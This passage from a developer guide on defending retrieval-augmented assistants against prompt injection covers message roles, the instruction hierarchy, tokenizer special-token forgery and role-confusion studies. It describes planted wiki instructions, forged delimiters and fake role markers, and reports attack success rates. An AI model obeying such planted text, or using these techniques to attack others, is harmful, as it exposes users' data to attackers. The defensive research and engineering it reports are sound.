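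Marking retrieved text with delimiters doesn't make it safe to let the assistant act on what it reads. David C recommends a rule from a public exchange between two developers: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. While a wiki block is in its prompt, the assistant can still answer questions, but it shouldn't be able to email personnel records.

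## Choosing the message role for retrieved text

The policy assistant's assembler also has to choose a message role for its blocks. A role labels the whole message from outside, unlike a delimiter, which sits among the text it marks.

### The order of priority

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority among roles for cases where instructions conflict. OpenAI publishes its order in the Model Spec. The October 2025 text has these levels, from highest to lowest:

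| Level | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec that no message can override |
| System | OpenAI's system messages, and some rules in the Model Spec |
| Developer | Messages from whoever built the application |
| User | Messages from the person asking |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec that the context can override |
| No authority | Assistant messages, tool messages, and quoted or untrusted text in any other message |

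The model should first collect every possible instruction from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages, then drop any that conflict with a higher-level instruction or a later one at the same level. If the company limits the model to questions about policy and an employee asks for a football score, the model should follow the company's instruction. If she asks for a short answer and then for a detailed one, it should follow her second request.

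The order has changed. In the first version, from 2024, tools ranked last of four. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by thezvi, gives the order as platform, developer, user and tool. Tool messages now have no authority of their own. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two updates after October 2025, in December 2025 and August 2026. The notes describe small edits and new guidance on teenage users and questions with false premises, but mention no change to the order of authority. Gros and Gleave, who cite the December text, also describe tool messages as having no authority.

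The Model Spec is a target for how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the document up to three months ahead of what its models do. Training can lag behind an update, miss unusual situations, or teach a model the right answer for the wrong reason. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will ignore an instruction just because the Model Spec gives it no authority.

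Other companies publish less about this. Gros and Gleave report that Meta expects its Muse Spark model to follow the instruction hierarchy. They add that many other providers accept messages in OpenAI's format but don't appear to publish a rule for which messages take priority. The format only determines how to label a message, though a developer could easily assume that OpenAI's order of priority comes with it.

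### Quoted text and tool outputs

OpenAI's rule that quoted text has no authority by default applies even inside a developer message. Text counts as quoted if it is in quotation marks, JSON, XML, YAML or an `untrusted_text` block. OpenAI recommends `untrusted_text` where it is available and one of the other formats where it isn't. If a developer pastes in a document without marking it as quoted, the model should try to infer where the document begins and ends, but OpenAI warns that this can be extremely difficult.

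In one of OpenAI's examples of delegated authority, a shop's developer quotes a customer's preferences in the developer message and tells the model to use them only for style. The customer has asked for a thank-you at the end of every reply and for any shipping discount he wants. The model should add the thank-you and refuse the discount.

A user can also delegate authority without saying so. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's README file. In such cases the model should follow low-risk instructions that are clearly intended, ignore unrelated ones, and ask before doing anything with serious side effects.

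This makes the lowest level less absolute than it appears in the table. Suppose the employee asks the policy assistant to follow the wiki's steps for entering a carry-over request. Her request covers the steps for filling in the form but not the planted sentence about the outside contact, and the model has to notice the difference. OpenAI gives a similar example in which a user asks an agent to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, and someone has added a step that turns off two-factor authentication. The agent should stop and ask. An attacker therefore has a reason to make an instruction look like part of the task.

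### Keeping retrieved text out of privileged messages

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* tells developers not to put untrusted text in developer messages, because doing so "gives attackers the highest degree of control". It recommends user messages instead.

The order of priority explains the rule. If the assembler pastes a wiki block unquoted into the developer message, after the company's instructions, the sentence about the outside contact gains the company's authority. The employee can't override that sentence by asking the assistant to keep her question private, because her message ranks lower. The sentence can also replace one of the company's own rules, because a later instruction takes precedence over an earlier one at the same level.

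Quoting the block should remove that authority, but a forged closing mark could restore it. In a user message, the same forgery would give the text only the employee's authority.

The rule applies to the handbook as well. Suppose it includes an instruction for staff to take questions about medical leave to their managers. An assistant that treats this instruction as meant for itself may refuse to answer them. When the company wants the assistant to follow a rule from the handbook, a developer should copy that rule into the system message as fixed text, so that later edits to the handbook can't change how the assistant behaves until someone reviews them.

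Retrieved text can also reach a privileged message through tool descriptions and templates. In OpenAI's format, a system or developer message lists the available tools and describes each one. If the assembler includes wiki page titles in its search tool's description, anyone who can name a page can write into that message. An employee's display name or job title can have the same effect if a template inserts it into the company's instructions.

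A framework may build the messages without showing them to the developer, as in the older LangChain tutorial, which inserted retrieved passages into the system message. A developer can check by putting a unique, harmless word in a test document, asking a question that retrieves the document, and printing the final list of messages. The word shouldn't appear in any system or developer message.

### What a role adds to a delimiter

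The application sets a message's role in a separate field, and the chat template encodes it with special tokens that ordinary text shouldn't be able to produce. A wiki editor who types the word "system" into a page therefore doesn't move the page into a system message, although the editor can type the closing mark of a block. Developers also train models on conflicts between roles, with datasets such as IH-Challenge. Models have no such training on a random closing mark that the assembler has just generated, so they have to rely on the explanation in the system message.

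These advantages depend on the application encoding messages correctly, so that characters in a document can't turn into a real role marker. They also depend on the model following the role labels. If the model instead infers the role from the style of the text, a wiki page written like a company instruction may have the same effect whatever the role of the message it's in. This is a form of role confusion, in which a model treats text as coming from a different role than the one on its label.

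Even when both conditions are met, a role can't replace delimiters, because it applies to the whole message. If the assembler puts nine blocks from four sources into one tool message, all nine have the same role.

### A user message or a tool result

With privileged messages ruled out, the assembler can put the blocks in a user message or in a tool message.

| | Blocks in a user message | Blocks in a tool result |
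|---|---|---|
| Company's instructions | System or developer message | System or developer message |
| Employee's question | User message | User message |
| Extra messages | None | An assistant message that calls the search tool |
| Authority of an unquoted instruction in a block, according to OpenAI | The employee's | None, unless someone delegates it |
| Main risk | The model mistakes the wiki's words for the employee's | The model trusts the wiki's words because a tool returned them |

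If the model decides when to search, the blocks normally go in the tool result. But many applications search first and then call the model once. To use the tool role, such an application has to mock a tool call by writing an assistant message in which the model appears to request the search, followed by a tool message with the same call ID. OpenAI allows developers to send assistant messages that the model didn't produce.

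Under the Model Spec, retrieved text seems safer in a tool message than in a user message. Suppose the delimiters fail and the model reads the wiki's sentence about the outside contact as part of the surrounding message. In a user message, the sentence looks like a request from the employee, who may be entitled to have her questions sent to someone else, and if the retrieved blocks come after her question, it looks like her latest request. In a tool message, it has no authority by default.

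In its advice on agents, OpenAI recommends putting untrusted input in user messages rather than developer messages. This comparison covers only those two roles, so it doesn't conflict with the order in the Model Spec. It also doesn't establish whether moving text from a user message into a mock tool result makes an application safer.

### How mock tool results performed

Gros and Gleave expected that it would. They tested seven models on three tasks in which a model judges someone else's answer:

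- The model decides whether an answer to a school mathematics problem is correct, with the right answer supplied (GSM8K).
- It scores a reply from 1 to 10 (MT-Bench). An attack succeeds if an empty or worthless reply gets at least 5.
- It chooses the better of two replies (Arena-Hard). An attack succeeds if the planted reply beats a genuine one outright.

Gros and Gleave ran 18 automated searches for a successful attack on each combination of task, model and prompt layout, using three attacking models with six runs each. In each search, the attacking model had seven attempts to improve a single piece of text, which it tested on 20 questions. They then tested the best version on 60 new questions. Giving each layout the same number of searches makes the comparison fairer than using a fixed list of attacks, which might happen to suit one layout.

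The table shows the average attack success rate on the mathematics task. All four layouts put the judge's instructions in a system message. In the last layout, the warning that the answer is untrusted also appears in the tool description.

| Model | User message | Mock tool result | User message with a warning | Mock tool result with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
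| GPT-5.4 mini | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

Without a warning, the mock tool result did worse for all seven models. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for every model except GPT-5.4.

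The contrast is largest for GPT-5.4. A warning protected it well when the answer was in a user message, but when the answer was in a mock tool result, attacks succeeded 63% of the time despite two warnings. Sonnet and Gemma had their lowest attack success rates with the mock tool and the warnings together, though for Sonnet the difference from the warning alone could be due to chance.

Across all three tasks, Gros and Gleave made 60 comparisons between layouts with and without the mock tool. The tool clearly raised attack success in 29 and clearly lowered it in one, for Gemma on the mathematics task. The other 30 were inconclusive.

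On the scoring task, much of the attacks' apparent success came from the code that read the scores. It took the first number in square brackets, so if the judge quoted a planted "10" and then gave a score of 1, the attack counted as a success. Gros and Gleave repeated the searches with code that took the last number instead. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rate with a user message fell from 80% to 2%. With a warning, it fell from 89% to almost zero, so the higher original rate didn't mean the warning had made Sonnet easier to fool. With the mock tool result, the success rate was still 21%, and this placement did worse in 11 of the 18 comparisons. An application that acts on a model's verdict should read it from one fixed place in the reply, whatever role it uses for the documents.

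Attacks on the third task were much harder, perhaps because the attacker didn't know whether its reply would come first or second. Success stayed at 13% or below for six of the models in every layout. For Qwen3 8B, however, the mock tool raised success from 14% to 53%. It also made this model a worse judge when nobody attacked it. The model chose the weaker of two ordinary replies 33% of the time, compared with 16% without the mock tool.

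### Added reasoning and other limits

Most of the models answered without extended reasoning, the text that some models write before they reply. Gros and Gleave therefore repeated the mathematics test on GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning set to medium.

| Layout | Default setting | Medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| User message | 75% | 25% |
| Mock tool result | 97% | 27% |
| User message with a warning | 65% | 10.5% |
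| Mock tool result with a warning | 94% | 8% |

Reasoning cut the attacks' success rate in every layout and nearly removed the difference between the roles. But the attacks had been found against the default setting, and an attacker who searched against the reasoning model might find better ones. The repeat also used a different OpenAI interface, so reasoning may not account for the whole change. The two Qwen models reasoned by default in the main test, and the mock tool still raised the attacks' success rate on both.

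These percentages may not hold for the policy assistant. The attackers in the test wanted a favourable verdict, while someone who edits the wiki may want the assistant to give a wrong answer or send an email to an outside address. Each test attack also had to use the same text for every question. A wiki editor can write text for a single question, which could make real attacks more successful.

The tool calls were also artificial. The models received a record of a call they hadn't made, without the history a real agent would have. Gros and Gleave suggest that imitating a real agent more closely might change the results. They also cite a small earlier test from the SecAlign project, in which attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded only 1% of the time when the data was in a dummy tool result. But those attacks were simple and unrefined. OpenAI has released models since GPT-5.4 that may behave differently.

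The results still remove the main reason for inventing a tool call. When an application searches before calling the model, an invented tool call adds messages but doesn't dependably protect against attacks. The results give no reason to move a real search tool's output into a user message, since Gros and Gleave didn't test real tools and many attacks on user messages also succeeded.

### Giving orders and supplying facts

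Gros and Gleave suggest that a message's role signals both whether the model should follow instructions in the message and whether it should trust the facts there. The model should not take instructions from tool output, but in training that output is usually right. The result of a calculation, or the top few results of a web search, is often more accurate than the user's claims or the model's memory.

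This would explain why the mathematics task was so vulnerable. Many of the successful attacks claimed that an earlier check had already confirmed the answer. A model could refuse every instruction from a tool and still believe such a claim, because the claim isn't an order. Other attacks posed as an authority or demanded a verdict, and a model that gave in to those broke the hierarchy. Gros and Gleave didn't report success separately for the two kinds, and they present their explanation as speculation. GPT-5.4's response to the warnings fits the explanation well, but Sonnet's and Gemma's fit less well because warnings worked for them even with the mock tool.

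In the policy assistant, a wiki page could include a statement that the personnel department has confirmed a ten-day limit for everyone. If the model treats whatever a search tool returns as true, the employee gets the wrong number even though the message it came from has no authority. Changing the message role can't fix this, so the assistant still depends on its source headers and on a rule that the current handbook takes precedence.

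Gros and Gleave propose letting developers mark a tool result as executable or non-executable. For example, a list of tasks the user has asked an agent to complete would be executable, while an answer under evaluation would not. This would give the model a clearer signal about which instructions to follow, but it would still need another signal about which claims are reliable.

For tasks that involve an action, OpenAI recommends passing only specific, validated fields from outside text to later steps. The policy assistant could use this method to fill in a carry-over request. One model call, with no access to tools, would read the blocks and return a number of days and a block ID. Code would check that the number was within the permitted range and that the ID belonged to the handbook. A second call would fill in the form without receiving the retrieved text. The number field would keep out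 the wiki's sentence about the outside contact, but it could still hold a wrong number. OpenAI warns that such isolation doesn't fully remove the risk.

### Roles for the policy assistant

The table applies these rules to the text that the policy assistant handles. Every retrieved block keeps its delimiters, whichever role it has.

| Text | Message role | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| The company's instructions, including a warning that retrieved text is untrusted | System or developer | A developer writes them, and no code inserts text from documents |
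| The employee's question | User | It comes after the retrieved blocks, in a message of its own |
| Blocks that the application finds before it calls the model | User | A mock tool call adds no dependable protection |
| Blocks that the model requests with a real search tool | Tool | The format expects them there, but the model may trust them too readily |
| Handbook blocks | The same as wiki blocks | Reliable evidence doesn't need authority over the assistant |
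| A handbook rule that the assistant itself must follow | System or developer | A developer copies it as fixed text and reviews every change |
| Page titles, job titles and display names | User or tool | Other people can edit them, so they stay out of the instructions and tool descriptions |
| A passage that the model must approve or reject | User | The mock tool did most harm on a yes-or-no task |
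| A summary that repeats claims from documents | User | It keeps the block IDs, so that the claims don't look like the employee's own |

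## Converting messages to tokens without creating false roles

The code that converts messages to tokens determines whether text in a wiki page can produce a real role marker. This code may be part of the application, part of an open-source library, or run by a hosting company.

### How a chat template renders messages

The examples here use an invented model with five special tokens. Its markers and IDs don't work on any real model.

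| Marker | Token ID | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `~START~` | 9000 | The prompt begins |
| `~SYSTEM~` | 9001 | A system message begins |
| `~USER~` | 9002 | A user message begins |
| `~ASSISTANT~` | 9003 | The model's reply begins |
| `~END~` | 9004 | A message ends |

The policy assistant sends three messages: the company's instructions in a system message, the retrieved blocks in a user message, and the employee's question in a second user message. The chat template goes through them in order:

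1. It writes `~START~`.
2. It writes `~SYSTEM~`, the company's instructions and `~END~`.
3. It writes `~USER~`, the retrieved blocks and `~END~`.
4. It writes `~USER~`, the employee's question and `~END~`.
5. It writes `~ASSISTANT~` and stops, and the model continues from there with its answer.

A correct prompt therefore has eight markers: one start, one system, two user, one assistant and three end markers.

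Hugging Face calls the last step the generation prompt. Without it, some models may continue the employee's message instead of answering it, though others don't need this marker. An application can also write the first few characters of the reply, for example to make the model produce JSON. The template then omits the end marker from the last message. The correct number of markers therefore depends on these settings as well as on the messages.

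### String assembly and token assembly

With string assembly, the application joins the markers and the content into one string, then tokenizes all of it:

```
text = render(messages)           # markers and content together
ids = encode_with_markers(text)   # finds markers anywhere in the text
```

With token assembly, it encodes each message's content as plain text and adds the markers as numbers:

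```
ids = [9000]
for message in messages:
    ids.append(role_id[message.role])
    ids.extend(encode_plain(message.content))
    ids.append(9004)
ids.append(role_id["assistant"])
```

Suppose a colleague's wiki page about the company's previous chatbot includes the sentence "The old prompt began with ~SYSTEM~ and a list of rules." The two procedures encode the marker's eight characters differently.

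| Procedure | Token IDs for `~SYSTEM~` in the wiki chunk | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| String assembly | 9001 | The start of a system message |
| Token assembly | 93, 411, 872, 93 | Eight ordinary characters |

In string assembly, `~SYSTEM~` appears twice, once in the template and once in the wiki page, where the colleague used it only to describe an old chatbot. The tokenizer can't distinguish the two, so the rest of the page and any blocks below it, up to the next `~END~`, now follow a real system marker.

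Token assembly prevents this if the plain-text encoder is set to ignore markers. The encoder then produces only ordinary IDs, so nothing typed into the wiki can make it return 9001. The application also has to send the finished IDs straight to the model. If it turns them back into text for a server that accepts only strings, the server's tokenizer may read the colleague's characters as a marker.

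Mistral, which develops language models, replaced ordinary text markers with reserved ones. According to Mistral's *Control Tokens*, its first tokenizer encoded role markers like any other text, at about three tokens each, and a user could type them into a message. Assembling prompts from token IDs alone wouldn't have prevented this, because the markers had no IDs of their own. Later versions use control tokens, which exist only as IDs and first appear in training during fine-tuning.

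*Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), a post for the security company HiddenLayer, describes the same order, with software encoding the content first and then adding the markers. Some serving software separates these steps in its code. The message renderer in vLLM's *inkling encoding* requires a tokenizer with one function for text and another for special tokens. Many other tools still combine content and markers in a single string.

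### Default settings in current tokenizers

In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy warned that tokenizers which recognise special tokens in their input can create a vulnerability equivalent to SQL injection. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) illustrated the warning with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini model. By default, Hugging Face's tokenizer turned the characters of a role marker into one reserved ID. With the `split_special_tokens` setting, added a year earlier, it turned the same characters into six ordinary tokens.

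The documentation now gives these defaults:

| Software | What happens to marker characters in text | Setting for retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face tokenizers | They become the reserved token | `split_special_tokens=True`, on the content alone |
| tiktoken, `encode` | The function raises an error | `disallowed_special=()`, or use `encode_ordinary` |
| llama.cpp, `llama_tokenize` | They stay plain text unless the caller allows special tokens | `special` set to false |
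| llama.cpp server, `/tokenize` | They become the reserved token | `parse_special` set to false |
| Mistral's tokenizers after V1 | They stay plain text | None, if the application uses token assembly |

Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* confirms that the default Karpathy criticised is still in place. Willison thought Hugging Face's chat-template function should handle the problem, but wanted confirmation. It doesn't appear to, since the templates insert the content into a string before the tokenizer reads it, as Hamel shows in *Tokenization Gotchas*. Turning on `split_special_tokens` at that point would also break up the template's own markers, so the setting is useful only if the application encodes the retrieved text separately.

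Hugging Face recommends letting the template function tokenize its own output, which it calls "usually the safer option" because it avoids duplicated markers. That is a different problem from marker characters appearing in a document.

tiktoken, OpenAI's open-source tokenizer, has the most cautious default. It stops with an error when it finds a marker's characters, so the developer has to choose how to encode them. This can interrupt a retrieval application that contains no hostile text. LangChain has a token-based text splitter with the same default, so one wiki page about chatbots could stop the company from indexing its documents.

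For retrieved text, the developer should turn off tiktoken's check with `disallowed_special=()`, which encodes the marker's characters as plain text, or call `encode_ordinary`, which does the same thing slightly faster. The first solution in tiktoken's error message, adding the marker to `allowed_special`, is wrong for retrieved text because it produces the reserved token.

The `encode_to_numpy` function in a packaged copy of OpenAI's *tiktoken / core.py* is an exception. It accepts the same settings but always passes the full set of special tokens to the underlying encoder. If a developer turns off the check there, marker characters become reserved tokens instead of plain text. Developers who use this function for speed should test it in the installed version.

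llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own hardware, has different defaults for handling markers depending on how the developer calls it. Docs.rs' *Function llama_cpp_sys::llama_tokenize* describes a function that treats markers as plain text unless a flag allows them. But according to llama.cpp's *server : add parse_special option to /tokenize endpoint*, the server's tokenizing endpoint recognises them by default. A developer has to test the server's chat endpoint separately, because neither default establishes how the server encodes messages sent there.

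Mistral's tokenizer library, mistral-common, needs no setting to keep user text from producing control tokens, because those tokens have no text form. This protection may not hold if another tool loads the same model and gives each control token a string that its tokenizer recognises.

OpenAI's openai-harmony library converts a list of messages into token IDs for the company's open-weight gpt-oss models. Its source code defines structural tokens as a separate type, and the renderer raises an error if one of them has no ID. This design fits token assembly, though developers should still confirm that message content stays plain text.

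Text from a document should never supply the content type or tool name in a harmony message, and tool names should come from a fixed list. One of OpenAI's examples passes the characters of a structural marker in the content type field, and the format puts a tool's name in the role's place in the message header.

### Real markers and look-alike text

Token assembly determines which IDs reach the model, but the model can still read the characters those IDs represent. After correct encoding, the colleague's `~SYSTEM~` is four ordinary tokens that look like a system marker when printed.

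In Yeung's GPT-4o example, the opening of a system message takes three tokens when the tokenizer recognises the markers and 13 when it doesn't. The word "system" has the same ID in both versions because only the markers around it are reserved. Yeung reports that look-alike text can still make the model treat an instruction as more authoritative, though probably less so than genuine markers would. The post gives examples but no success rates.

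*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) found that placing text resembling a chat template in tool results raised the average attack success rate on AgentDojo from 5% to 32%.

Correct encoding is still worth having because it ensures that a fake system message in a wiki page has different tokens from the company's real one, even if the model doesn't always treat them differently. Without it, the two messages can be identical at the token level, and no amount of training could teach the model to tell them apart.

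The distinction disappears for models such as Llama 2 and Mistral's first version, whose role markers consist of ordinary tokens for brackets and letters. A wiki page that contains a marker's characters can produce the same token IDs as the template, or nearly the same ones. Applications that use these models have to escape those characters in each chunk, as they do for forged delimiters.

### Accidental faults

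A prompt can also have the wrong markers when the documents contain nothing unusual.

If the application uses a template for the wrong model, the tokenizer has no reserved IDs for the template's markers and splits them into ordinary text, so the model receives a prompt with no roles it recognises. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates*, the tokenizer stores the template as `tokenizer.chat_template`. A developer can print it and compare it with the one the model's maker published.

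Markers can also appear twice. In *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, the developer irvingjr describes a prompt with two start markers. The template had written the first into a string, and the tokenizer added the second because `add_special_tokens` was true, which is the default for Hugging Face tokenizers. A developer who renders the string first has to set that option to false when tokenizing, since Hugging Face warns that duplicates can reduce a model's performance.

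Some templates don't support every role. In Hamel's Llama 2 example, the template puts the system message inside the first user message. In the policy assistant, that would place the company's instructions and the retrieved blocks in the same turn, even though the application sent them separately. Llama 2 is old, but any template that lacks a role has to merge that role's messages into others, leave them out or reject them.

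A familiar role name can also have a different purpose in a different model. For the gpt-oss models, the system message holds the model's identity, the date and the level of reasoning. The developer's instructions belong in the developer message, as in OpenAI's Model Spec. A developer who builds the prompt by hand and puts everything in the system message is using a format the model wasn't trained on.

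Markers can also go wrong between turns. A gpt-oss model ends its final answer with a stop token instead of the normal end-of-message token. When the application saves the answer in the conversation history, it has to replace the stop token with the end-of-message token. Otherwise, every earlier answer in the next prompt ends with the wrong marker.

String and token assembly can also produce different sequences from text that looks the same. Hamel compared a training program, which encoded a short text and a marker separately, with a server that joined them first. The training program produced three tokens, including a newline before the marker, while the server produced two because the tokenizer had dropped the newline. In the Llama 2 example, string assembly and token assembly gave the opening bracket of a marker different IDs.

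A developer who switches to token assembly for security can therefore produce token sequences that differ slightly from those the model saw in training. The training format is the correct one. For instance, Mistral's V2 and V3 tokenizers add a space each time they encode a piece of text, while the later Tekken version doesn't. The maker's library is the best guide where one exists. Otherwise, the developer can compare the two methods on ordinary text without markers. The sequences should match except for spaces and newlines near the markers.

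### The marker-count check

Hamel recommends converting the tokens back to text just before the model runs, which reveals a missing newline or an extra start marker. A reserved token and its look-alike print as the same characters, so detecting a false role requires comparing token IDs.

It has two parts:

1. Encode each chunk alone, with the same function and settings that the application uses for message content, and confirm that the result contains no reserved IDs.
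2. Take the full sequence that will go to the model and confirm that it has exactly the expected number of each marker.

For the invented model, the code could look like this:

```
reserved = {9000, 9001, 9002, 9003, 9004}
expected = {9000: 1, 9001: 1, 9002: 2, 9003: 1, 9004: 3}

for chunk in chunks:
    if reserved & set(encode_content(chunk.text)):
        stop("reserved ID in chunk", chunk.id)

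prompt_ids = assemble(messages)
found = Counter(i for i in prompt_ids if i in reserved)
if found != expected:
    stop("wrong number of markers", found)
```

The page about the old chatbot shows why the second part is necessary. A developer might encode the chunk with `encode_plain`, find no reserved IDs, and conclude that the prompt is safe. But if the application assembles the prompt as a string, the full prompt has two system markers instead of one, and nine markers in total instead of eight.

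The check is useful only if some test chunks contain the model's real markers written out as text, because otherwise both procedures pass. A marker inside a harmless sentence is enough for these tests, and no instruction needs to follow it.

A chunk encoded alone can wrongly fail the first part. If the tokenizer adds a start marker to everything, even the handbook's sentence about holidays will contain a reserved ID. The developer has to turn this off, with `add_special_tokens=False` in Hugging Face or `--no-bos` in llama.cpp's command-line tool. The tool's Debian manual page also lists `--ids`, which prints only the token IDs, and `--no-parse-special`, which treats markers as plain text. A developer can check a chunk for markers by running the tool with and without this last option, since the IDs will differ if the chunk contains one.

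tiktoken has a function called `is_special_token`, which seems made for this check. But in the packaged copy, it relies on an attribute that the class never sets, so calling it would cause an error. A developer can build the list instead by passing each name in `special_tokens_set` to `encode_single_token`, which returns its ID.

The expected marker counts can come from a reference prompt that uses the same settings but replaces the text of every message with a harmless word. A person should check this prompt once against the model's documentation, because a wrong template would put the same mistake into both prompts. Comparing the order of the markers is also sensible, since a missing marker and a false one of the same type would cancel out in the count.

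Many formats, including harmony, start every message with the same marker, followed by the role's name as ordinary text. In these formats, the code has to count the start markers and read the name after each one. Otherwise it would accept a system message in place of a user message.

If the check fails in production, the application should return an error and log the chunk's ID. It shouldn't delete the chunk from the collection, because a page that documents chat templates may contain markers for good reason. Once the encoding is correct, the page can stay as it is, and quotations from it will still match the stored text.

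### Hosted models

A developer who calls a hosted model usually sends a list of messages and never works with the token sequence. OpenAI tells developers who use gpt-oss through an API or a provider such as Ollama that the provider handles the formatting. Developers who use hosted models normally can't see the final token IDs or the setting that controls marker characters in content. Chang and colleagues note that the chat templates of closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are proprietary, so developers can't inspect those either.

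You can run tiktoken locally to estimate how many tokens a request will use, but its settings don't affect how OpenAI's servers encode the text.

For a hosted open model, the provider's software matters as much as the model's format. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* is a guide for companies that serve the gpt-oss models and developers who want to test a provider. Two providers can offer the same model with different encoding code, so a result from one doesn't apply to the other.

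When the tokenizer is public, a developer can use the input token count that most services return as a partial test of whether the provider turns marker text in documents into real markers. The developer sends the same harmless document twice, adding a marker's characters the second time, and compares the counts. In Willison's Phi-3 example, the marker took one token when the tokenizer recognised it and six when it didn't. A rise of one would therefore suggest that the provider creates a real marker, and a rise of about six would suggest that it treats the characters as plain text. If the count doesn't change, the provider may have removed the characters.

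When the result is unclear or shows a real marker, the assembler can alter the marker's characters before sending the chunk, for example by inserting a space. Deleting the marker is riskier because the text on either side can join to form another one. The assembler should note the alteration in the provenance record. This method requires a list of the model's markers. For a closed model, the developer may not have this list and would then have to ask the provider how it encodes message content.

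## How far models respect role boundaries

Correct encoding puts the wiki's text inside a user or tool message and prevents the page from producing a real role marker, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses the role label. During training, a model may also learn to rely on clues that usually accompany a role, such as how users phrase requests.

### Measuring role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, used role probes to measure how far models respect role boundaries. At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. A role probe is a linear classifier that uses weighted sums of these numbers to estimate how likely the token is to belong to a system message, a user message, the model's own reasoning, its reply or a tool result.

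To train a probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of general text for each model and placed every passage inside the markers of each of the five roles in turn. Since the words were the same in all five versions, the probe could learn only how the markers changed the activations. Ordinary conversations would be poor training data because user messages differ from tool results in wording as well as in their markers.

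They then applied the probes to 200 real conversations, first with the correct markers and then with all the text inside tool markers. The table shows the average probabilities for the text users wrote.

| Model | "User", in user markers | "User", in tool markers | "Tool", in tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
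| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The "user" score stayed between 76% and 88% inside tool markers, whereas it would have fallen to nearly zero if the markers determined the role. In the policy assistant, a wiki sentence phrased like an employee's request could therefore register as user text even in a tool result.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether this score predicts what an agent does. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a private file. The command was always the same, but the text around it came from 212 templates. Some attributed the command to the user, some to a tool, and some gave no source.

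Over 1,000 trials, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest "user" scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The score still predicted obedience after Ye and colleagues controlled for the source that each template claimed. Templates that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by score. A false claim about a passage's source can thus affect how the model represents the passage, which is another reason to keep such claims out of block headers.

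### Position in the prompt

System messages normally come first, and gpt-oss-20b seems to have learned to treat early text as system text. Ye and colleagues removed the markers from conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly marked system message at the 100th token. That message's "system" score was about 5%, while unmarked text at the beginning scored close to 100%. Even when the system message came first, the score dropped quickly with position.

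The scores also helped predict which instruction the model would follow in 160 prompts where the system and user messages conflicted. Ye and colleagues measured this with AUC, a scale on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions based on the ratio of "system" to "user" scores had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for predictions based on the number of tokens.

This is weak evidence for keeping the company's instructions short and putting the most important rules first, because gpt-oss models take a company's instructions in a developer message and the probes had no developer category. In the Gemini tests described earlier, a warning worked better after the retrieved text than before it, so a high "system" score may matter less than placing the rule close to the text it applies to.

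### Limits of the probe results

The four models have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger models to future work. The 1,000 agent trials and the position test used only gpt-oss-20b, which is unusually easy to mislead. In a separate test with ordinary hidden commands, it followed them 26% of the time, compared with at most 2% for the other models.

Those other models included gpt-oss-120b, where user text in tool markers still had a "user" score of 85%. A high score therefore doesn't mean a model will obey. Ye and colleagues would attribute the refusals to attack patterns the model memorised in training. The model may instead use information from the markers that a linear probe doesn't capture.

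The markers have some effect, since the probes learned to distinguish the roles on identical text. But the results suggest that wording often outweighs the marker when they indicate different roles.

### Following the system message

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models conflicting instructions that a program could check. For example, the system message asked for at least ten sentences and the user asked for fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six such conflicts, and swapped the instructions between the system and user messages so that a model's general preferences, such as for short answers, wouldn't decide the result.

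The models followed a single instruction 75 to 91% of the time. When two instructions conflicted, they followed only the system message's instruction in 10 to 46% of cases on average. GPT-4o averaged 41%, below the smaller GPT-4o mini at 46%. Adding a sentence to the system message saying that the model must always follow that message's instruction raised GPT-4o's rate on the simple prompts from 47% to 64%.

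Geng and colleagues also found that appeals to authority, expertise or consensus influenced the models more than the system and user roles did. A wiki page might likewise influence a model more if its text includes a claim that the personnel department approved it.

The six models tested in *Control Illusion* are now old. GPT-5 mini, a newer model, scored 84% on OpenAI's own test of conflicts between system and user messages, but the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. *Control Illusion* also covers only this kind of conflict, so it doesn't measure how models handle instructions in retrieved text.

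### Changing only the role

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) kept text the same and changed the role around it. They inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and selected tasks where the model carried on without correcting it. They then asked the model to check its work, either without repeating the wrong step or after repeating it in another role. The table shows how often the model explicitly identified the mistake on arithmetic problems.

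| Model | Not repeated | Repeated in a user message | Repeated in a tool result | Repeated in a system memory block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |

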